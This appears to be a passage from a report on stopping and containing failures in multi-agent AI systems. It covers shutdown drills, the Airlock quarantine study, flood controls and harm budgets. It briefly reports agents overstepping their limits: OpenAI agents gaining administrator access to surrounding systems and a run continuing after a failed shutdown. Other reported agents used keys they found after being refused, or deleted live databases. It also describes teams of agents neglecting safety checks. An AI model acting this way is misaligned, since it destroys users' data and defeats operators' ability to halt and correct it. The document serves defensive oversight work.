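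A rule agreed beforehand also settles when a pause is worth its cost. Suppose pausing a run wastes $20,000 of computing, and letting a real incident continue costs $5 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if the alert has more than a 0.4% chance of being real. Staff deciding in the middle of the night, with a colleague's experiment at stake, may well demand far more certainty. The threshold would be higher for an agent partway through placing a financial hedge or a hospital's drug orders, where the pause itself can do harm.

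Politicians disagree about who should decide when to slow or shut down a dangerous AI system. Stan describes a bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let the homeland security secretary order it. A rival Senate bill would leave the decision to the companies. A government order could help if a company refused to act, but it would be slow to help when staff have failed to halt an agent, and it would still depend on the company's own shutdown mechanism.

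### Drills

An operator can test a stop by starting a harmless agent designed to set off the monitor and measuring the time until the agent's last action. Some drills should be held at night and without warning, because detection, decision and halting all depend partly on who is on duty.

One successful drill is weak evidence that a stop works, because a stop that fails one time in ten will still pass a single test 90% of the time. Thirty drills have about a 96% chance of exposing that fault, but running so many is practical only if most of them are automated. OpenAI plans to test its controls regularly with automated probes. On 18 September, two days before the failed shutdown, California governor Gavin Newsom signed an order telling state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

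The operator should measure the drill's result from outside the agent's system, for example from network traffic, and keep measuring for some time after the stop. A control panel may show that everything has stopped while a forgotten copy is still running, as OpenAI's staff found on 29 July. Large models also run across many data centres designed to survive the failure of any one part, and Stan notes that a company may not control all of them. The operator therefore needs a current list of where its agents run, and a block on new launches so that a scheduler doesn't replace agents that were just stopped.

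### A default when nobody answers

In August, OpenAI was planning an automatic stop that would end an evaluation if the people paged did not respond. In September, somebody responded within three minutes, but the run continued. The stop should therefore depend on whether the activity has ceased, and acknowledging the page should not cancel it.

One way to do this is to give each run a 15-minute permit that must be continually renewed. When a severe alert fires, renewals end, and the run stops when its permit expires unless an authorised person has established that the alert was false. The stop therefore doesn't depend on a shutdown command getting through. In September, this would have stopped the agent at most 27 minutes after its first query, instead of 162.

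The program that enforces the permit can also fail, so the drills should include it. It also has to run where agents can't change it, which is hard to ensure given that OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the systems around them in July. If the renewal service breaks down, every run stops. That is usually acceptable for training and evaluation, because staff can restart from a saved copy and lose only a few hours' work.

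## Airlock: an experiment in stopping only the affected agents

An operator with a working way to stop agents still has to decide which ones to stop. If five agents have read another agent's faulty output, stopping only that agent leaves the five working from bad information, but stopping the whole group destroys all the sound work in progress. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to stop only the agents the fault has reached, and gives OpenAI's July 2026 incident as one motivation.

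The main example is a smart home. When the system starts, a planning agent gives an assistant a schedule for the devices. The assistant then handles a request every two seconds, and about three in ten requests make it switch a desk lamp. The assistant remembers earlier turns, so a mistake in one carries over to the next. A separate automation agent commands two other devices every five seconds and never reads the schedule.

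In the experiment, one schedule entry was wrong, and an alert fired 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, in a typical run, the assistant had already sent 7 faulty lamp commands and would have sent 13 more if nobody intervened. Clearing a queue would not have helped much, because agents had issued only one of the 76 harmful actions that were still preventable when an alert fired. The other 75 would have come from work that had not yet started.

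### How Airlock follows a faulty output

Airlock works in four steps:

1. **Permissions only narrow.** A sub-agent gets a permission only if its parent has it and the administrator allows it. If the parent can control rooms 1 and 2, and the administrator allows the sub-agent rooms 2 and 3, the sub-agent can control only room 2.
2. **A log records who read what.** A supervising program on each computer carries the agents' messages, files and commands. The agents never hold the passwords for devices, so their commands have to go through a gateway that the program controls. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, the log assumes that it used everything it received.
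3. **An alert starts a forward trace.** The controller marks the faulty output as tainted, then every task that read it, then every task that read something those tasks produced afterwards. If B reads the faulty schedule at 10.05, a report that C took from B at 10.02 is still clean.
4. **Airlock quarantines the tainted work.** It pauses each tainted task, withdraws the task's permission to act, and holds its outputs and pending commands.

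Full quarantine also stops harmless work, such as an assistant's answers to unrelated questions. Airlock therefore has a second mode, the optimized cut. This mode can leave tainted agents running and block only their routes to actions the operator has marked as protected, such as lamp commands.

### A minimum cut on five nodes

The optimized cut treats agents' unsent messages and commands as links in a network. A *minimum cut* is the lowest-weight set of links whose removal leaves no route from the fault to a protected action.

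Suppose a faulty planner P can reach a lamp L through three agents, A, B and C. Blocking a link loses some sound work, measured in minutes.

| Link | Cost of blocking it |
|---|---|
| P to A | 9 |
| P to B | 2 |
| A to C | 3 |
| A to L | 1 |
| B to C | 5 |
| C to L | 6 |

Blocking everything the planner sends totals 9 + 2 = 11 minutes, and blocking both links into the lamp totals 1 + 6 = 7. Blocking P to B, A to C and A to L gives the lowest total, 2 + 3 + 1 = 6.

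If the links were pipes with capacities equal to their costs, they could carry 1 unit of water along P–A–L, 3 along P–A–C–L and 2 along P–B–C–L, all at once. Any set of pipes that stops the flow must therefore have a total capacity of at least 6, so no set of links with a lower total cost would work.

Airlock also considers blocking a link only if the order to block it can arrive in time. If A will write to C in two seconds and the order takes four seconds to arrive, Airlock can't include that link in the cut. The remaining option with the lowest total weight is to block both links into the lamp, for a total of 7.

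In the real system, one switch can block several links. If the links blocked by different switches only partly overlap, finding the least disruptive set of switches can take impractically long in a large network. Airlock's switches are usually nested, so that one blocks everything another does. For example, pausing an agent also blocks everything that withdrawing its lamp permission would block. When the switches are nested, the calculation takes about 0.03 milliseconds.

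The agents keep working while this happens, so Airlock starts with temporary holds that may block more than necessary. It waits for each computer to confirm the holds and send its log up to that point, then releases the holds it doesn't need.

### What happened in the smart home

The table gives averages over five runs for each control after the late alert.

| Control | Faulty lamp commands | Answers using the bad schedule | Correct answers | Automation commands |
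|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Reject the planner's output | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's future links | 11 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 0 | 32.6 | 0 | 10 |

Rejecting the planner's output had no effect because the assistant had already read it. Both modes of Airlock stopped the faulty lamp commands and left the automation agent running. Stopping the planner's team did the same, and it also shut down the assistant, as full quarantine did. The optimized cut kept the assistant answering, but none of its answers was correct, and most users would probably prefer no answer to a wrong one.

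When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, the simplest control, rejecting the planner's output, worked best. It prevented every faulty command and kept all 45 answers correct. Airlock's two modes each averaged 9 correct answers, because the block arrived before the assistant's first read in only one run out of five.

The optimized cut's results also depend on how the operator values each kind of work. In simulations of the early alert, counting tainted answers as worthless led the cut to block the bad schedule in all 120 runs, while counting them as useful work led it to let through 13,556 wrong answers.

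Zhan and colleagues also ran 161 tests with language models and physical lamps. The agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, which in most runs contained one false booking. The model that read the false booking accepted it every time. Without containment, the agents issued 135 wrong lamp commands and room announcements after the alerts. With Airlock they issued none, and the lamps' own history showed that none of the 704 commands Airlock held had reached a lamp.

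These tests support the optimized cut more strongly. When the planner had read the false booking, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered, while the cut let the assistant answer five correctly, all except the one about the wrongly booked room.

### How much sound work survived

The wider comparison used scripted workflows with seven agents on three sites. A run counted as clean if no tainted protected action went through after the alert.

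| Control | Clean runs, out of 54 | Sound work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the faulty output | 3 | 100% |
| Cut the faulty agent's future links | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop everything downstream | 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 54 | 100% |

Stopping the team had worked well in the smart home, but it failed in 39 of the 54 runs. Once agents read work from other teams, team boundaries are a poor guide to where a fault has spread.

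The medians overstate the difference between Airlock's two modes, the optimized cut and full quarantine. In 48 matched runs, the optimized cut kept an average of 4.3 percentage points more work than full quarantine, a difference that could be due to chance, and it needed more than twice as many control messages. It had a clear advantage only when tainted agents kept starting new tasks and taking undeclared actions. In ten such runs, it kept all the sound work, while full quarantine kept 54%.

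A stripped-down version of Airlock held tainted outputs and actions but didn't pause any agents. It was clean in all 54 runs, kept a median of 94% of the work, and sent the fewest messages of the three. So most of the benefit seems to come from the log of which agent read what, and an operator could get that benefit without calculating a minimum cut.

Existing agent frameworks have cruder controls. In A2A, Google's protocol for handing tasks between agents, cancelling the faulty agent gave a clean result in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling everything always gave a clean result but kept none of the work at risk. LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows, can return to a checkpoint from before the fault. This gave a clean result in all 18 runs, but it kept only 16% of the work without redoing it, and the agents repeated 25 outside actions.

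The study covers 1,832 runs on the test network, 24,266 simulations, and the 161 runs with physical lamps. Its weakest result is on scale. With 63 agents, a single program had to collect all the logs and fell as much as 90 seconds behind, and only one of 22 runs was clean, though Airlock correctly reported that it could not confirm containment. OpenAI's message board had about 1,200 agents, so this version would have been far too slow there.

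### Stop messages and deadlines

At the busiest site, 99% of stop messages took effect within 2.3 seconds, more than five seconds before the first preventable lamp command, which came 7.6 seconds after the alert.

Many agent actions are much faster. The coding agent that followed Windows junctions into live files deleted about 470 files a second, so it would have deleted roughly 1,100 in 2.3 seconds. An operator could delay each protected action by three seconds, which would give nearly every stop message time to arrive. People would hardly notice the delay when switching on a lamp or sending an email.

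When Zhan and colleagues delayed the stop messages by four seconds, the optimized cut still prevented every tainted action. A version that ignored deadlines let one tainted action through across 12 runs because it relied on a block that arrived too late. A single failure is weak evidence, but it is the kind one would expect from ignoring deadlines.

### What Airlock takes for granted

Airlock's guarantee depends on three assumptions: the alert correctly identifies the source of the fault, every outside action goes through the gateway, and the agents don't try to evade the controls.

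It is difficult to ensure that an alert identifies the source of a fault. In 36 tests, the alert identified only a later symptom, and Airlock started its trace there every time. That was enough in 27 tests, but in the other nine, the trace missed a second branch that the true source had also fed. Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or time limit, but an agent that acts on a wrong calendar entry breaks neither rule.

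Alerts may also come very late, or never. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error entered a median of 18% of the way through the run, and its visible symptom appeared a median of two-thirds of the run later. An agent or tool flagged a problem in only 31% of the runs, although 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of the runs with such evidence, no agent acted on it. Because the study covered only failed runs, these figures don't show how often agents catch their errors in time, but they suggest that Airlock's well-timed alerts are optimistic.

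The second assumption fails if a task has left something running elsewhere. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) lists scheduled jobs, queued work and delegated credentials among the things that can outlive the process that created them. Airlock can block these only if they pass through its gateway. The third assumption may fail if agents gain administrator access to the systems around them, as OpenAI's agents did in July, because they could then attack the log and the gateway.

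Even an accurate log shows only what an agent read, and the agent may have ignored the faulty part. In a trial with three coding agents, a reviewer received an outdated document three times, and Airlock marked 11 of the 22 entries on their shared board as tainted. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a tool that also checks for influence through meaning. The tool found 93.5% of the harmful flows in its own benchmark, and 92.1% of its reports were correct. Its audit runs offline, so the tool would be more useful for clean-up than for an emergency stop.

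Airlock doesn't repair agents' memories either, which is why the assistant gave no correct answers after the late alert. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes tracing which memories and plans depend on a faulty one, then redoing only the affected steps. Somebody must first identify the faulty memory, and some damage can remain if the record is missing a dependency.

### Errors in longer chains

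When many agents work in sequence, an error spreads further before a late alert stops it. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted one error at the start of a chain of calculations, each of which used the result of the one before. The error spoiled an average of 0.93 later stages in a three-stage chain and 4.67, out of a possible five, in a seven-stage chain. Part of this growth is built into the test, since a calculation that starts from a wrong number will normally come out wrong. A single Claude model also did all the stages, so the experiment only imitates a team.

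Recovery varied by type of error. When a tool failed visibly, the model did the calculation by hand and recovered every time. When an instruction was ambiguous, the model recovered in 30% of runs. It never recovered from corrupted context, conflicting results or a premature action. Retrying didn't help, because the bad input was still there.

Chen and colleagues then had a model act as a router that could detect and correct an error before passing the work on. It recovered from 67% of the hidden errors when it received the correct value from the previous stage. Without that value it recovered from 8%, no better than the simple methods. The router contained errors mainly because it could compare the work against trusted information. A checking agent in the smart home would likewise need the original schedule from a source that the planner couldn't alter.

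### Why agents in teams check less

Agents are often well placed to raise the alert themselves, but being in a team seems to make them less likely to look for problems. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams met business goals better than single agents but behaved less in line with their intended values. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

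In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both targets. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight coding agents that could not message each other.

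With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. So an operator can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the model alone or from the team's record on a different task.

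Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on human bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. The teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation is much weaker for the news task, where they accounted for 16%, which could be chance.

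Peer review didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. The best remedy was to name one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. With this remedy, the share of sepsis cases caught rose by an average of 32 percentage points across the five models, compared with 24 points from using a single agent. On the news task, it closed about two-thirds of the gap.

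This remedy conflicts with containment, because an agent that can change any file has a large blast radius. One compromise would let the safety lead read and test everything and pause the work, but not change other agents' files. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that version. They did test a rule requiring every coding agent to report safety concerns to the manager, and it did not close the gap. The lead would therefore need an explicit duty to test the finished system, since an agent that never runs it has nothing to report.

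## Which controls transfer to agents and which do not

Engineers built most of the older controls for floods, in which each message, frame or call does little harm and the damage comes from the total. Some agent failures follow this pattern, but others do all their damage in one command, which a limit on volume does not prevent.

### The cases compared

| Case | What multiplied | Harm per action | Could anyone undo it? | What revealed it | What ended it |
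|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET, 1980 | Copies of three routing updates | A little processor time and memory | Yes | The outage | A patch to ignore one node's updates |
| AT&T, 1990 | Resets of switches | One switch out of service for seconds | Yes, except the lost calls | Failing calls | Less signalling traffic |
| Bedlam, 1997 | Replies to all, and repeated deliveries | Up to 13,000 unwanted emails | No | An overloaded mail system | A bug fix and cleared queues |
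| Boston hospital, 2002 | Looping frames | A little network capacity | Yes | The outage | Routers that divided the network |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Share orders | About $115 per trade | Only in six stocks | Staff who saw positions growing | A stop after 45 minutes |
| Replit, 2025 | Nothing | A live database | Yes, by rollback | The user | Already over |
| OpenClaw texts, 2026 | Text messages | One unwanted text | No | The people who got them | Not reported |
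| Accounting agent, 2026 | Paid calls | About $3.33 | Not the spending | Not reported | Not reported |
| DN42 scan, 2026 | Rented servers | About $2.15 an hour each | Partly, by refund | A card charge | The operator, about a day later |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Nothing | A live database and its backups | Yes, after about three days | The founder, within ten minutes | Already over |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Messages, and agents joining in | From a harmless note to a break-in | No | Monitoring, two weeks before the attack | Runs that ended for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face cutting off access |
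| OpenAI, September 2026 | Queries to an outside chatbot | One forbidden query | No | Monitoring, within 12 minutes | A manual stop, 150 minutes after the alert |

In the cases where something multiplied and the outcome is known, operators usually had to cut off whatever was multiplying. AT&T is the exception, because slowing all signalling was enough to bring the amplification ratio, m, below 1. Of the older cases, Knight is most like an agent failure, because its orders were valid and most of its trades stood.

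### Where agent errors differ from floods

A flood of requests stands out by its volume, but an agent's harmful action can look just like a useful one. *Bounded Agents* tests a system that blocks dangerous combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing someone outside the company. On a public set of test attacks, the system stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. About 60% of the 510 attacks meant to do direct harm succeeded, because each needed only one action that the agent had permission to take. In a separate test, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded, and 12 of those created calendar events that matched the type of change the user's own task required.

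An agent's actions also vary far more in harm than network frames vary in load. Frames use about the same resources each, so counting them is a fair measure of load, but an agent may take 10,000 harmless steps and then delete a database. A single limit strict enough for deletions would block most ordinary work, so agents need separate limits for different kinds of action.

When a switch drops a frame, that copy is gone, but an agent that is refused may try something else, as the agents at PocketOS and Improvado did with keys they found. So a limit on one tool may only move the activity to another. If an agent can reach customers by email, text and web form, the limiter should count customers contacted by any route.

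Errors can also persist without growing. Yuhang Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, planted a harmful step in an agent's plan and had the agent criticise and revise the plan for ten rounds. After each round, AI judges rated how severe the harm would be. For the strongest models, each rating was about 1.02 to 1.03 times the one before, a total increase of 20% to 30% over the ten rounds. The increase may be chance, because the study covered only 110 runs and most of the confidence intervals for this ratio include 1. GPT-5.5's ratio was slightly below 1, at 0.994.

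These figures suggest that self-criticism did not reduce the harm. They don't show that agents fail to remove their own errors, because the experiment put the harmful step back after every revision. The rating scale may also have hidden some growth. If it ran from 0 to 5, as the severity scores for the tasks did, a plan that started at 4 could not have averaged more than 1.025 per round.

Above all, Wang's ratio describes the severity of one agent's plan, which is different from m. A false statement can reach 50 more agents without becoming more severe. *HARP* (2026) looked at spread directly by comparing the harm to a whole workflow with the harm at the agent where it began. When an attacker took over one specialist agent, the other agents reused its output and based decisions on it, and the final harm was substantially larger than the original manipulation.

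Errors that occur at a steady rate are hard to catch with volume controls. An agent that quotes an old price in 20 emails a day misleads 600 customers in a month without any change in its traffic. To find the error, someone has to compare a sample of the emails with the price list. If one email in ten is wrong, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one wrong email.

### How far each control carries over

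| Control | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient cap | Fully | It limits every message, right or wrong, provided it counts the people on a mailing list |
| Exposure cap | Fully, for money, servers and other things that are easy to count | Even a slow fault reaches it, and closing a position or a server restores the allowance |
| Hop limit | Partly | It ends long chains, but an agent can start a new message with the count at zero |
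| Gapping near the source | Partly | It restrains one busy agent, but the total grows with the number of agents |
| Circuit breaker | Partly | It stops repetition that shows up in a measured signal, but not a single deletion or a normal-looking error |
| Selective quarantine | Partly | It needs a complete log and an alert that names the true source |
| Loop removal | Not at all, outside fixed workflows | Agents can create new links, and much useful work is itself a loop |

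Spanning tree can remove loops because the switches can detect every cable between them and the blocked ones are spares. Agents have no fixed set of links, and OpenAI's agents created an unplanned one by using a software repository as a message board. Many loops also serve a purpose, such as when a reviewer returns work to a writer, and cutting that link ends the review. GitHub can break loops between its workflows because it controls what triggers each one.

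A hop limit transfers better if the platform attaches the count to the task. An agent that drops a conversation and opens a new one about the same order would then continue from the old count. This still fails when the task passes through a shared file or another company's system that doesn't preserve the count.

Selective quarantine is the only control in the table that engineers have tested mainly on agents. Airlock worked well with seven agents and badly with 63, so for now a large deployment also needs a cruder control that halts a whole team or blocks every action of one type.

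### Alarms on growth

A circuit breaker for cascades needs a signal that separates growth from a busy day. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) derives one for errors that pass between agents. Suppose each agent reads the work of k others. In each round, β is the chance that it picks up an error from any one of them that has it, and δ is the chance that an agent with the error drops it. While few agents have the error, their number changes each round by a factor of about

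1 − δ + βk.

The error spreads if βk is larger than δ. With k = 5, β = 0.04 and δ = 0.1, the factor is 1.1, so the number of affected agents doubles in a little over seven rounds. If each agent read only two others, the factor would be 0.98 and the error would slowly die out. (When some agents read many more others than the rest do, a property of the whole network called its spectral radius takes the place of k.)

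*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proposes a similar measure, recalculated every round, of how many further false contributions a false claim produces. Both measures require a person or system to recognise the error first, which is often the hardest part. The estimates also depend on the choice of model. For one version tested in *From Spark to Fire*, the fit often put β at its maximum and δ at zero, which would make βk/δ infinite. A sudden rise in such a ratio is probably more informative than its exact value.

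*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) describes a method operators can use before deployment to predict how strongly errors will spread through a system of agents. The method measures how each agent responds to errors on its own, then combines the results. It predicts relative strength, so it is better suited to choosing between two designs than to setting an alarm threshold.

Message traffic is easier to measure. If the platform records which message prompted each new one, it can estimate m without judging whether any message is true. The estimate should include messages that a rate limit blocked, because an alarm counting only sent messages could miss the cascade.

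### Why more agents do not average out a shared fault

Suppose each of 50 agents has a 3% chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, an average of 1.5 agents fail each day, and seven or more fail on fewer than one day in a thousand. If a shared fault makes all 50 fail together on 3% of days, the average is still 1.5, but the whole fleet fails about once a month.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, work this out for large fleets. Both are economists in the US Federal Reserve System, and they borrow a measure from banking, the average harm in the worst 5% of cases. In their example, a shared fault such as a bad model update occurs 3% of the time and costs every agent 1 unit of harm. Each agent's own errors add 0.15 on average. The shared fault makes up three-fifths of the worst 5% of cases, so the average harm per agent in those cases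 is

0.6 × 1 + 0.15 = 0.75.

The overall average is only 0.18. In a simulation with 2,048 agents, the figure was still 0.752. Without the shared fault, it would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew, because individual errors average out. Nagaraj and Lee chose all their numbers for illustration, so the pattern matters more than the values.

Splitting the fleet into groups that can't contact each other doesn't protect against a bad update that every group installs. Running different models would help, but Nagaraj and Lee show that such agents could still fail together if they copied each other more under stress. In their model, the worst 5% of cases exceed the average by 0.12 when all the agents form one group, by 0.023 with 16 separate groups, and by 0.011 with 64. The excess falls slowly because the variation in an average of independent groups shrinks only with the square root of their number,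 so halving it takes about four times as many groups. This reduction also requires the groups to face independent conditions, and a market panic would reach all of them.

Nobody has yet tested whether agents copy each other more under stress. The closest evidence Nagaraj and Lee cite is an experiment in which language models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for people.

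Separation works much faster against a fault that starts in one place and spreads. If each affected agent would pass the fault to two others on average, an outbreak reaches about 80% of an undivided fleet, 20% of a fleet in four groups and 5% of one in 16. However, the groups must be separated along every route by which the fault can spread. Suppose each affected agent passes the fault to an average of 0.8 others through shared tools and passwords, which is too few to sustain an outbreak, and to another 0.4 by persuading them through messages. The total is then 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. An operator who separated only the passwords would miss the spread through messages.

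The practical remedy for a bad update is to install it in stages. If five of the 50 agents get the update first and the fault shows up there, the other 45 never receive it. Monitoring the first five therefore protects the rest, but only if the fault appears before they are updated too. The fault in AT&T's update took about a month to appear. Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring cannot reduce irreversible harm from a shared fault, but they assume that review always comes too late, which need not be true of a staged update.

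### Harm budgets and the scores they need

An operator who wants one limit across emails, payments and deletions has to express their harm in a common unit. The scores that *Bounded Agents* counts against its harm budget are one attempt. Each gives 40% of the weight to how many people or systems a mistake would affect, 40% to how hard it would be to reverse, and 20% to how sensitive the data are. Some examples:

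| Resource | Reach | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user's calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Customer's personal record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Sending external email | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Live database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

An external email scores almost as high as the live database, and can score higher under different weights. With 80% of the weight on irreversibility and 10% on each of the other factors, the email scores 0.92 and the database 0.89.

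Scores like these may be good enough for deciding which single actions need approval, but adding them up gives strange results. If each external email used 0.78 units of budget, 50 emails would need a budget of 39, which would instead allow 44 uses of the database. The default settings also lower the budget's ceiling by 30% at each step down a chain of sub-agents. If the first agent's ceiling were 1, its sub-agent's would be 0.7, too low to send one external email.

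Estimated dollar cost would be a better unit for a running total, even if the estimates were rough. If a wrong email costs about $5 and losing the database costs $200,000, a budget of $250 allows 50 emails and no deletions. The budget would still block the deletion if the database estimate were 100 times lower. Emails are harder to price because a wrong one could do anything from annoying a customer to revealing the whole customer list, so the price of an email should depend on what the agent has been able to read.

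*Bounded Agents* suggests using expert rankings of actions and records of past incidents to set the weights in a related score that determines which actions need approval. Incident records will be thin for the worst events, which most organisations have never had. Besides the harm score, the design has separate ceilings for irreversible effects, delegation depth and computing cost, so one badly scored action can't use up every kind of allowance.

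### A design for 50 email agents

Consider a company with 50 agents that write to customers, suppliers and each other. Each agent has a token bucket that allows a burst of 20 messages and then 60 an hour. If a bad update affects all of them and staff need 30 minutes to stop them, the agents can send

50 × (20 + 30) = 2,500 messages.

Adding a shared bucket with a burst of 100 and a rate of 300 an hour limits the total over the same 30 minutes to 100 + 150 = 250 messages, however many agents go wrong at once. The individual buckets stay, so one faulty agent can take no more than a fifth of the shared hourly rate.

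**Recipient cap.** Each message may go to at most five people, counted after the server expands any mailing list, unless a person approves a larger number. Without that approval, the 250 messages can reach at most 1,250 recipients, compared with 250,000 under Exchange Online's default limit of 1,000 recipients per message.

Each message carries a **hop count**, which starts at 0 when a person or a schedule prompts the message and rises by 1 with each reply from one agent to another. The platform refuses messages with a count above 3. Even if every recipient is an agent that writes to five more, one message leads to at most 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 messages, including itself. Other companies' systems might drop the count, so agents are also limited to six automatic replies a day to any outside address.

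Suppose the agents normally send 50 messages every 15 minutes, and 20 of them are replies to other agents, so m is about 0.4. The growth alarm pauses all replies between agents if the platform's estimate of m reaches 0.64, or 32 replies for every 50 messages. Random variation alone would trigger it in about 0.8% of 15-minute periods, or roughly once every four working days. If the alarm requires two such periods in a row, false alarms fall to about one every two years, although real traffic is less regular than this calculation assumes.

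Because of the wait, even a fast cascade runs for 30 to 45 minutes, long enough for 250 to 325 messages. During the day, the alarm is therefore no better than an attentive person. At night, when it may be eight hours before anyone looks, the shared bucket alone would allow 2,500 messages, as many as the original design allowed in half an hour.

The alarm would not go off if all 50 agents separately began sending wrong payment reminders, because none of those messages is a reply to another agent. An alert that counts messages over the shared limit would catch that case. It would also go off at busy times, so it should notify a person and leave the agents running.

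The main drawback is delay. Suppose that in one hour of an eight-hour day, demand rises from 200 messages to 500. The shared bucket is empty after 30 minutes, and a queue then grows to 100 messages by the end of the hour and takes another hour to clear. Of the day's 1,900 messages, 450 wait, for an average of 10 minutes and at most 20. If 2% of messages have more than five recipients, staff also have 38 to approve each day. The stop command must also delete any queued messages.

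A 20-minute wait is harmless for most invoices but not for a customer locked out of a hotel room. The operator could reserve part of the burst for urgent messages or raise the shared rate to 500 an hour. The higher rate would remove the queue and increase the 30-minute limit only from 250 messages to 350.

### Whether strict caps give up too much

The case against strict caps is that companies use agents to get more done, and every limit reduces how much the agents can do. Huang and Zhou accept this loss in exchange for containment. *Bounded Agents* measured the loss from permission checks on 949 combinations of a user's task and an attack. The share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. With approvals, completion fell by 10 points for banking tasks and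 did not fall for travel tasks, so the average is a poor predictor of the loss in any one deployment.

In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Molly Wang (2026) objects to caps on how many agents another agent may start. A helper that works on a copy of the code, with no network access, uses computing power but can't damage the real system. Wang would let agents start such helpers freely, within a computing budget, and deduct from the shared risk budget only when a helper gets authority to act. In a simulation, the risk budget allowed a 5% risk of catastrophe and each deduction was 1%. Deducting for every helper limited the agent to five candidate solutions. Deducting only for the solution it put into effect let it compare 14, and the result was worth 5.75% more after computing costs.

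Authority still needs a strict limit. If each agent with authority starts three helpers, fewer than one in three helpers should get authority themselves, or the chain may never end. Molly Wang calculates that if every agent with authority has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and passes authority to an average of 0.6 others, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the chain is 1.2%. At an average of 1.4, the chance is 52%, and making each agent 500 times safer lowers it only to 51%. The model is idealised because it allows a chain to continue for ever, but it supports letting the 50 email agents draft without limit and capping what they send.

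### Whether permissions matter more than rates

*Bounded Agents* argues that an agent's authority to act matters most. An agent with no access to external email can't leak documents by email, whatever instructions an attacker puts in its inputs. In tests that simulated an agent fully under an attacker's control, permission checks cut the success rate of data exfiltration from 75–100% to zero without slowing the agent's actions.

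Operators should remove an agent's permission for any action it doesn't need before they set rate limits. An email agent doesn't need the power to delete a live database, and removing that power protects the database better than any rate limit. But an email agent has to send email, and Boyd's assistant had permission to send all 500 of its texts. For actions that an agent must be able to take, the operator can only limit how many it takes, whom they reach and how long a mistake can continue.

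Reviewing each agent's permissions separately can also miss problems that arise when agents interact. Reid and colleagues warn that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own, and they list conversational loops among the possible failures. For example, two agents with permission to email each other can keep replying until a hop limit or a budget stops them.
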